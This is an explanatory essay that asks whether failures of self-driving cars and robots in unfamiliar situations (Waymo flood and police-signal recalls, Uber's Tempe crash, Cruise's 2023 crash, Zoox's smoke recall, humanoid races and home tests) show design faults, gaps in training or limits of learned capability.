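# Failures of robots and self-driving cars in unfamiliar situations, and whether they show a limit of learned capability

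## What counts as an edge case and what would count as a capability limit

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under the control of learned software, meaning software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on examples. Driverless cars and a growing share of robots are examples. They can work for long stretches without trouble and then fail at a flooded lane, a closed road, a small obstacle or a camera that someone has moved by a few centimetres. Some people who study these failures attribute them to poor design decisions or missing training data, which engineers can fix, while others see a limit on what learned software can do.

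Flooded roads are a good example. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars deal with dense traffic every day, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that they had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes in a year than human drivers. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a Texas road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they "may slow but not stop" at a flooded lane, according to the wording quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). People drive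 into floods too, but few would call stopping a difficult decision.

The cars also make the opposite mistake. Futurism's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* describes a car that sat in a traffic lane in front of a small puddle during a rainstorm in Austin, while at least two others drove into a flooded road and stopped in the water. In San Francisco on 18 November 2026, the mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck in flooded streets. One had stopped in the shallowest lane, blocking the best way through for everyone else, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

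### How an embodied system works

A driverless car repeats five steps in a fixed order, many times a second. It senses the street through cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), which turn what they detect into numbers. Its software then recognises what is there, for instance that the grey patch ahead is water and not asphalt, and perhaps how deep it is. It predicts what will move and where, for instance that the van in front is about to brake. It plans whether to stop, turn round or drive through, and then acts through the brakes, motor and steering. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for such cars, divides the driving task in much the same way, into detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, preparing and carrying out a response, planning manoeuvres, and controlling speed and steering. The hardware and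 software that can do all of this without a human driver make up an automated driving system (ADS).

A failure at any of these stages can put the car in the water, and a bystander's video would look the same whichever stage failed.

Engineers build the chain in two main ways. In a modular system, the stages are separate pieces of software, some learned and some written by hand, and each passes a defined result to the next. An engineer can read those results directly and see, say, "water, 30 centimetres". The other way is to train one network that takes in camera images and outputs movements. The network may still hold the information about the water, but only as a pattern of numbers spread over many units, with no agreed place to look for it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network for robots that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the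 shelf", and outputs the movements of the arm. Many real machines mix the two designs. In all of them, the learned function that turns what the system senses into what it does next is called its policy.

### Edge cases, rare events and unfamiliar ones

A policy learns from recorded or simulated situations. The training distribution is the mix of these situations, including how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift means that conditions in use differ from the training distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) situation is one unlike those in the training data.

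"Edge case" is a much looser term. It usually means a situation the developer considers unusual, and people often disagree about which situations qualify, especially about emergency scenes. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) finds no unified definition in the field. Some writers use "edge case" only for one condition at its extreme and "corner case" for an unusual combination of normal conditions, but the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably.

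Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, offer a stricter definition that depends only on the data. Let x be what the sensors record of a new scene, y the correct label for it, and P the distribution of the training data. The scene is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. There are two main ways for this to happen:

- The label itself is new, so P(y) ≈ 0, while most of the picture looks normal. An aeroplane on a city street would be an example for a network whose training images contain no aeroplanes.
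- The labels are familiar, so P(y) > 0, but the picture as a whole is not, so P(x) ≈ 0. Fog does this to a network that has only seen clear weather.

As the paper points out, a corner case therefore stops being one once someone adds it to the training set. Two engineers with the same data should agree on what counts as a corner case, provided they first agree on a measure of similarity. They need one because no two street images are identical, so a literal reading would make every new image a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues address this by estimating how close a new image is to the training images in the network's internal representation. The larger caveat is that the definition depends only on what the training data covers, and a network may handle something it has never seen or fail at something that appears in its data a thousand times.

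Being rare and being OOD are therefore different properties. Electric scooters were OOD for many driving systems in the month they arrived in a city, even though hundreds were already on the streets. Snow is common in a Denver winter but would be OOD for a network trained only in Phoenix. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing its cars in snow that November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A child running out from behind a parked van is rare on any one trip but need not be OOD, because developers know about it and can stage or simulate it as often as they like. Schmidt and colleagues note that one published classification lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell self-driving systems that work only in traffic jams.

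How rare a situation seems also depends on the number of miles driven. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the research, cites a definition of "rare" situations as ones that occur often enough to cause trouble for a full fleet but are missing from the design documents. Suppose one kind of situation occurs once in a million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 80 years, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet it twice a week. If there are a thousand such kinds, the fleet meets one of them every thousand miles, and a repair that handles ten kinds removes only one percent of the encounters. The many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common are called the long tail. The San Francisco storm fits this pattern. Downtown had its wettest 18 November since 1918, Infobae reports, which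 made the day unusual for that city, but flooded streets had already made Waymo suspend service in five other cities in May.

The developer chooses the operational design domain (ODD), so it is not a property of the data. The California DMV rules define it as the operating conditions, such as kinds of road, weather and times of day, for which the developer has specifically designed the system. A company can draw the ODD too widely and let its cars into conditions that the training data barely cover. It can also narrow the ODD overnight. After the April flood, Waymo restricted its cars at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Such a restriction can prevent the next incident, but it does not make the driving policy any better at handling water.

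### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

A car that drives into a flood does not thereby prove that it lacks the ability to avoid one. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, and he takes his method from the study of infants and animals.

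Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. Psychologists suspected that clumsy hands might be to blame, so they showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they did expect objects to fall. Researchers also tried removing a physical obstacle for chimpanzees, with the opposite result. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. When a failure persists after the obstacle is removed, as it did here, Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that the competence is missing.

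The same procedure works on a robot. An engineer removes the suspected obstacle, leaves the learned part unchanged and repeats the task. It is difficult to decide what counts as an obstacle. If engineers mark the flood on the car's map, the car will avoid it, but only because they recognised the flood for it. A fair test removes the obstacle but leaves the hard part of the task to the machine.

Success can also be misleading evidence of capability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts an anxious student who knows the material but fails with one who passes by cheating. Similarly, a car that stops before deep water may be stopping only because the van ahead did. A single event is weak evidence for or against a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, treats one failed item as an observation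 rather than a diagnosis, and a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over many similar cases. Judging whether a car can handle floods would therefore mean observing it in many of them, at different depths, in different light and on roads with different speed limits.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model has intentions. They mean ability in the general sense, in which a batter who can hit home runs may well miss the next pitch. They also argue that we must decide what counts as the model before asking what it can do. In their analysis of language models, the core network is the model, and everything around it is part of the background conditions.

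That choice matters a lot for a robotaxi, because its network works alongside hand-written rules, an operational design domain (ODD) and remote assistance. In remote assistance, people at a distance answer queries from the car or suggest a path, but don't drive it. The service may therefore fail in a situation that the network can handle. Such a failure matters to a passenger stuck in a flooded junction, but whether learned software has reached a limit depends on what the network can do.

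### Four verdicts

Suppose a small delivery robot stops at a garden hose lying across the pavement and does not move again. At least four explanations fit what a passer-by can see.

Perhaps the network identifies the hose correctly and proposes a safe path over it, but a rule requires a remote assistant to approve every crossing, and the company has one assistant on duty for three hundred robots. This is a design or operating fault, because a rule, a priority or a staffing decision kept the system from using an ability it had. Engineers can check this by relaxing the rule or hiring more staff without changing the network. If the robot then crosses hoses but still stops for a sleeping cat, the network already had the ability it needed.

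If the robot stays put, or drives over both the hose and the cat, it probably lacks the ability. The training data may contain no hoses, so the network mistakes this one for a kerb. To test this, the engineers add a few thousand recordings of hoses and retrain the network with the methods they already use. If the robot then copes with hoses of other colours, in streets that the new recordings do not show, the failure was due to a gap in training. The test needs unfamiliar hoses because a network can do well on its training examples while learning little that carries over to new ones.

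Now suppose that the retraining works for hoses, but a week later the robot stops at a fallen branch, and after that at a strip of carpet. Each batch of data fixes failures on the objects it contains but does little for the next new object. Say that failures on new objects halve whenever the company collects ten times as much data. Going from one failure in a hundred encounters to one in ten thousand would then take between six and seven halvings, or more than four million times the original data. The robot could learn the ability, but nobody is likely to pay for that much data, so this is a practical limit. Whether a failure reflects a practical limit or a gap in training depends on how steeply failures fall as data grow and on what the data cost. A cheap, realistic simulator might turn a practical limit into a gap in training within a year.

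A limit in principle means that systems of this kind could not acquire the ability from any amount of data. For example, suppose a robot may cross a dead power cable but not a live one, and the two look identical on camera. The robot's policy can respond only to its input, so it could not treat the cables differently however much video it was trained on. A sensor that detects current would make the distinction possible, so this is a limit of robots that have only cameras, not of learned software.

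The broader claim in dispute is that learned systems will keep failing even when the input contains everything they need. A failure rate on new objects that levels off well above zero as data and networks grow would support this claim, if people watching the same video choose correctly. Poor data or a poor training method could also cause the levelling-off, so the claim also needs an argument that no system of the same kind could do better. A single system of that kind that did the task reliably would refute it. The range of systems the claim covers matters, because a limit on one network design is far easier to establish than a limit on everything that learns from examples.

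Waymo's flood incident in April does not fit clearly into any of the four. The car detected the water, which suggests that the fault was in a rule or in the planning stage. But it identified the water only as "potentially" impassable, and if the software could not judge the depth, it also lacked an ability.

On one view, such failures keep occurring because learned systems are fundamentally limited to reproducing patterns from their training data and lack the general understanding that lets a person deal with something new. On the other view, the failures are engineering problems that better data, sensors, rules and training methods will reduce, as they have reduced earlier ones. Only the second view implies that failures in situations nobody has yet trained for will keep falling towards the level that safe use requires.

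## Finding which part of a driverless car failed

Waymo's flood incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the four verdicts, partly because outsiders know what the car did but very little about what happened in its software. Waymo's engineers can replay the car's logs, but everyone else has to reconstruct the failure from recall reports, crash reports, accident investigations and whatever the company publishes.

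### What the records contain and leave out

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The form has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect, its cause, the chronology and the remedy, but companies often leave the cause blank. Waymo left it blank in the flood filing, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did the same in a filing about heavy smoke, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Yet the Zoox report mentions a root-cause investigation that took more than two weeks.

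Even with the blank, the description of the defect sometimes indicates which part failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox reported that a stopped or barely moving car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and set off again. Waymo's filing on school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), says the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which points to a planning priority. Other descriptions are too vague to identify the part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymo attributed its cars' entry into freeway construction zones to misplaced priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so the fault could lie in planning, in recognition or in both.

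NHTSA also collects companies' own reports on individual crashes. In one copy, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo describes where its car was, how the traffic light changed and how the queue moved in a Culver City collision, with the day and street names removed. Another copy on Platform Aeronaut lists the weather, the kind of road, the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. These fields are useful for counting crashes, but they do not record what the software detected or predicted.

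The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates in much more detail. It can obtain a car's internal records and publish them second by second. But its report on a fatal Uber crash in 2018 took 20 months, and the agency still depended on Uber for data. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the software: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and an adviser from Volvo, which built the car.

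### The questions, in order

A reconstruction follows the chain from the sensors to the brakes:

1. Did the sensors register the hazard? If the data contain no trace of it, the fault lies with the sensors or with the decision to drive where they could not cope, and retraining on the same kind of data will not help.
2. Did the software recognise the hazard? If the data contain the hazard but the software mislabels or ignores it, an ability is probably missing, and a gap in training becomes a serious candidate.
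3. Did it predict correctly what would happen next? This covers the movements of other people and vehicles, and also what the hazard would do to the car.
4. Was the right action available, and what outranked it? A car may "know" enough to stop and still drive on because a rule gives more weight to something else, such as keeping traffic moving.

The search should continue after one failed stage is found, because several stages can fail in the same crash and a good decision late in the chain can make up for an earlier mistake. The best check is to replay the recorded scene with one stage corrected and everything else unchanged. If the car then stops in time, that stage was a cause. Only someone with the logs and the software can do this, and even they will struggle if the car is driven by a single network that has no separate "recognition" result to correct.

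### The San Antonio flood

The car encountered the flood in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. In its NHTSA filing, Waymo described the crucial moment in one sentence, saying that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed."

The sensors must therefore have registered something. A broken sensor on one car also probably doesn't explain the failure, because Waymo said all 3,791 vehicles it recalled had the defect. That suggests a fault in software or rules that the whole fleet shared.

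It is less clear how well the software recognised the hazard. "Potentially untraversable" could mean that it made an uncertain estimate of the water's depth, or that it put all standing water in one category without estimating depth. The filing also doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water. That distance matters more at high speed, because a car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 40 mph, or about 17.9 metres per second, comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes about 53 metres. At 25 mph it takes about 21. If the software recognised water from 40 metres away, the car could stop comfortably on a slow street but not on this road, which would fit the recall's restriction to "higher speed roadways".

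Late recognition alone would not show which part failed, though. Braking harder, at 5 m/s², would have stopped the car within 32 metres if the wet road gave enough grip. The planning software would still have had to rank driving into the water above braking hard.

In this case, the software mostly had to predict how the car itself would behave in the water, including whether it would lose grip, stall or float. NHTSA names loss of control as the danger, but the filing does not show whether Waymo's software makes any such prediction.

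The software could stop for water in at least some conditions, since another Waymo car had stopped for a small puddle in Austin. Something overrode that response in San Antonio. One plausible reason is the danger of standing still in a fast lane, where the next driver might hit the car from behind. Software that gives this danger a lot of weight would slow down but keep going on faster roads in particular, as the recall describes. This is a conjecture, because Waymo left the cause blank.

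The public record is therefore consistent with the car recognizing the water too late, failing to estimate its depth, or giving priority to the wrong thing. Waymo could distinguish these faults by replaying the scene and giving the planning software the true depth early enough for the car to stop gently. The fault would be in recognition if the car then stopped, and in prediction or planning if it still drove into the water.

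The first remedy, restricting where and when the cars drive, does not help an outsider choose between the possible causes, because it works equally well for all of them. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* called it a software update, but according to the filing, Waymo imposed it through weather-related controls and changes to its maps. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Three weeks without a permanent repair is only weak evidence against the simplest explanation, a single badly chosen threshold, because a careful company would take time to test even a small change.

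For now, the most likely cause seems to be a design or operating fault, because the car detected the hazard and could have stopped. But if the software could not tell deep water from shallow, the cause could be a gap in its training.

### Tempe, 2018

A much older case shows how fully investigators can answer the same questions when they have the car's data. On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car with a human operator on board killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber changed the software later that year, so the case concerns an earlier version.

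The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, but its software never classified her as one. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as "other", switched between the two several times, and changed to "other" once more before settling on a bicycle.

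These label changes ruined the prediction because the software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever it received a new label, and it then usually treated the object as standing still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, and until the last moments it did not predict that any of them would enter the car's path. The design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could have projected such a path from a person's speed, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

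The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system also would not brake at full strength to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the operator, who was looking down towards her phone.

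The report's figures allow a rough check on which of these failures mattered most. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from the pedestrian when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. If the software had correctly predicted her path at that point, the car would have had just enough room to stop, even with the wrong label and Uber's cautious limits on braking.

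The situation was not rare. Test operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber also used moving dummies to train its operators for such encounters. The omission in the software was therefore a design fault, though the unstable labels may also reflect a gap in the software's training.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing mid-block and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber reported that, in a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the failure did not mark a limit in principle. Uber tested these changes together, along with others, so the simulation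 does not show which one was responsible for the improvement.

The NTSB nevertheless gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. That finding is compatible with the analysis of the software, because the operator was there to catch the mistakes expected of an experimental system.

### San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 shows why a search should continue after finding the first fault. Cruise was a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

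Before the impact, the main failure was in prediction. The software was tracking both the woman and the other car, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. About a second after they did, it lost continuous track of her. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Immediate braking would have avoided her completely, but the car sped up slightly and hit her at 18.6 mph.

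Other failures followed the impact. The software misclassified the collision as a hit from the side, after which the car was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. It began to do so about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and dragged the woman roughly 20 feet. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving.

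Losing track of a person whom another car has just hit looks like a missing ability, which more or better training might supply, but letting the car move again without waiting for a remote assistant was a design decision. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this fault could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so real driving would supply few examples. Yet within a month, Cruise had an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. A rule to stay still after such a collision can prevent the dragging even if the software still cannot recognise a person under the car.

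### Smoke and a hidden police officer

The smoke recall is harder to analyse because there is so little data. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put out cones. According to the NHTSA filing, the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote worker then guided it back out. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles on public roads.

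Smoke complicates the question about sensors because it can hide what is behind it and is itself a warning. The late braking suggests that the software eventually detected something, but Zoox did not say whether this was the smoke, a fire engine or another obstacle. Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which combines a failure of recognition with a failure of planning.

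On 15 July, Zoox released software that it said enhanced its cars' "existing capability" to detect smoke. If that is accurate, the cars could already detect smoke, but poorly, and the most likely cause of the failure is a gap in training. The evidence is thin, because Zoox reported only one such event and the filing gives no results for the new software in other kinds of smoke. Zoox also took steps to keep its cars away from active fires, so an absence of further incidents would not prove that the cars had become better at recognising smoke. The emergency scene may matter as much as the smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that, a week before the recall, the top US vehicle-safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

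In Waymo's November 2026 recall over manual traffic control, by contrast, the car at first responded correctly. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an article on the car site AutoSpies that paraphrases the filing, reports that officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction on 8 May. An officer signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and the Straits Times reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

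The car had evidently recognised the signal, but it had no way to keep the instruction in force while the officer was out of view. Public accounts do not show whether this was a design fault or a gap in training. It would be a design fault if Waymo's engineers had written a rule that cancelled the instruction too soon, and a gap in training if a learned policy relied too heavily on what the sensors showed at that moment. In the second case, training on examples with hidden officers might fix the problem.

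In Tempe, in San Francisco, and in the 2025 Zoox recall about people lying beside a car, the software had useful information and then lost or discarded it a moment later. Uber's repair kept an object's history when its label changed, which suggests that at least some of these failures can be fixed by giving the software better memory rather than a deeper understanding of the world.

### How far to trust a company's account

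A company has the best evidence about its own failure and the strongest reason to present it favourably. In the clearest example, Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA, and Koopman notes that a second report, on 11 October, also omitted it. The company later admitted giving the regulator a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (Transport Topics, 2024).

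An accurate account can still mislead by leaving things out. When Cruise published its consultants' findings, it wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman and had accurately tracked her before the other driver hit her. The car did track her accurately up to that point, but its software lost her soon afterwards. Koopman also interprets the consultants' report as showing that braking when she entered the lane would have prevented the impact. He recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

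Evidence from companies is still useful. Most of what is known about the software in the Tempe crash came from Uber, and it was very damaging to Uber. Time-stamped records that outsiders can examine deserve considerable trust, as do admissions that harm the company. Claims that an event was unforeseeable, or that new software would have prevented it, deserve much less trust until someone outside the company has checked them.

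In its sentence about the flood, Waymo admits that the car drove on after detecting a danger, which is embarrassing, but the sentence also implies that the sensors and recognition software worked. Without the logs, it is reasonable to accept that the car detected water but leave open how well it judged the depth.

The verdicts below are therefore provisional. None of them is "a practical limit" or "a limit in principle," because a single event cannot establish either.

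| Case | Where the chain failed | Provisional verdict | Who supplied the main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood, 2026 | Probably planning; recognition of depth uncertain | Design or operating fault; gap in training possible | Waymo |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 (history) | Recognition and prediction, then delayed braking | Design fault; gap in training possible in recognition | NTSB, using Uber's data |
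| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 (history) | Prediction before impact; recognition and planning after it | Gap in training in tracking; design fault in the pull-over | Cruise's consultants, as analysed by Koopman |
| Zoox smoke recall, 2026 | Probably recognition; sensing and planning uncertain | Gap in training, on thin evidence | Zoox |
| Waymo manual traffic control recall, 2026 | Memory of the officer's instruction | Design fault or gap in training | Waymo, through press reports |

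## Telling a robot's mechanical faults from failures of learning

In the driverless-car cases, the brakes and steering followed the software's commands, as far as the records show. Nobody can assume this of a robot that walks or handles objects, because its motors overheat, its joints wear and its battery runs down. A purely mechanical failure falls outside the four verdicts because it doesn't show what the software has learned or could learn.

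### What can make a robot fall

A walking robot stays upright by moving its feet and shifting its weight before it tips too far. Once it starts to tip, it behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its weight sits 0.9 metres above the ground, its lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. A small error of almost any kind can therefore become a fall within a second or so, and a video shows the fall but not the error. The main candidates are:

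- Power and overheating. A hot motor delivers less force or switches itself off, and a weak battery has much the same effect.
- Worn or miscalibrated parts. If the sensor in a hip joint is off by two degrees, the foot lands about three centimetres from where the software expects it.
- Slow control loops. Low-level controllers turn planned joint angles into motor commands and correct them using feedback from the sensors, as Gaba, Rana and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence*. If a correction comes 0.2 seconds late, the robot has to recover from twice the lean.
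- Missing touch sensing. Without it, a robot may not notice that a cup is slipping. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot maker claims that touch sensors and cameras in the palms let its humanoid pick out single pills, which it could not do before.
- An untrained situation. The policy meets a step or a floor unlike those in its training data.
- An operator's mistake, if a person was controlling the robot from a distance.

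Engineers can often tell mechanical faults from failures of learning if they have the robot's internal records. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes tests of a humanoid for bomb disposal. In 33 timed runs, the robot succeeded 19 times, fell 10 times and ended four runs in a stance it could not walk out of. The team traced six failures to wrong readings from force sensors and two falls to drift in the robot's estimate of its own position and movement. In four more falls, the robot stubbed its toe on cinder blocks because its foot followed a preset path and the estimate had drifted. These counts add up to twelve, two more than the number of falls, so some falls probably had more than one cause. None of these causes involved a learned policy, though a bystander could easily have concluded that the robot had never learned to step over a block.

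### The 2015 DARPA finals

Some of the best-known robot falls happened at the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Each team had one hour to get its robot through eight tasks in a mock urban setting, including opening a door and turning a valve. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), from the team that finished second, people controlled the robots remotely. The link to the robot usually carried little data, with periodic bursts of much more.

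The falls are therefore poor evidence about learned behaviour. According to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), another team's account, many teams reported failures caused by operators' mistakes. In NimbRo's own second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion. The robot also got tangled in debris, which the crew had never practised for. Freeing it took a lot of time and power, and its motors overheated, which made the job even harder. The causes included poor awareness of the surroundings, lack of practice and overheating, which would be hard to identify from a video of the stuck robot.

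Operators kept making mistakes in later contests. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that operator mistakes made up a significant fraction of the team's errors in the first two rounds of an underground contest. The team blamed the pressure, the number of computers the operator had to use and too little practice in unknown environments.

The team that placed second in 2015 now has a humanoid that can go through doors and sort objects in tens of seconds with little attention from an operator. This is clear progress, but it can't be measured against the 2015 score because both the tasks and the robot have changed.

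### Two half-marathons in Beijing

The humanoid half-marathons in Beijing are easier to compare because both covered 21.0975 kilometres. In April 2025, six of 20 teams finished, and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Xinhua (2026). Smithsonian Magazine counts 21 starters and reports that many robots regularly fell, lost their heads or spun out of control. Engineers accompanied the robots, including those that finished, to swap their batteries and pick them up when they fell, according to The Verge Today's *Humanoid robots half marathon beijing*.

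In April 2026, more than 100 teams took part, and a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, less than a third of the previous winning time. But WYSU (2026) reports that one robot fell at the start line and another bumped into a barrier, and it shows a third robot crashing into a board after the finish.

The race field also became more autonomous. TechRepublic's *China’s Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* (2026) describes the 2025 field as remote-controlled, while about 40 percent of the 2026 robots navigated autonomously. The rules favoured autonomous robots by multiplying remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to UNB (2026), and this multiplier decided the championship. Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that a remote-controlled Honor robot finished first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds,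 which the multiplier would raise to almost 58 minutes.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning. An Honor engineer told PBS (2026) that the company had built its robot with legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system, so heat and body design had evidently been concerns. The Belt and Road Portal (2026) reports that many teams used one of a few standard robot bodies, whereas designs had varied the year before. Better software, better motors and a proven body could each have produced faster times and fewer breakdowns.

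Honor's two times from 2026 are more informative. Its robot that navigated for itself took only about four percent longer than its remote-controlled one on the same course and day. If the two had similar bodies, autonomous navigation slowed the robot very little. The comparison doesn't test the running itself, because a remote pilot typically steers while software on the robot keeps it balanced. If both robots had fallen at the same bend, learned balance could still have been at fault, even in the piloted one.

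### Delivery robots on railway tracks

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot belonging to Coco Robotics. The robot had stood on the tracks for about 15 minutes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). A witness quoted in Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026) said that a nearby Uber Eats driver had contacted Coco to report the robot's location.

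Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" in a statement quoted by NDTV. If that is right, the robot's learned software did not cause it to stop. Over the next 15 minutes, nobody moved the robot or stopped the train in time, although Coco said that people monitor its robots and that the robots cross the same tracks every day, according to Futurism's *On the Rails*. This separate failure looks like an operating fault, and a better procedure for contacting the railway might have prevented the collision without any change to the robot.

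The explanation for the stop depends on the company's word. A wheel could also have caught beside a rail while the policy kept driving the motor until the motor failed, and the company could honestly call that a hardware failure. Motor temperatures and wheel speeds from the minutes before the stop would show which explanation is right. A US congressman, Patronis (2026), wrote to the NTSB two weeks later asking for information about the collision.

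Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) describes a similar collision in Fort Lauderdale the next day. This could be a second case or a garbled account of the first, since Patronis mentions only Miami. One or two collisions can't show how often these robots get stuck unless we also know how many crossings they made.

### Humanoids in the home

In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid from 1X. Neo took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load a few dishes into the dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). It took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher, according to the extract in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025).

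A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling Neo in this test, and Fortune (2025) reports that Neo did none of the tasks autonomously. The slowness must therefore have come from the body, the control equipment, the operator or the software that carries out the operator's commands. The test did not show how well Neo's own policy would have folded the shirt. A year later, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X still expected its first customers' robots to do only basic tasks alone and offered sessions with a remote operator for the rest.

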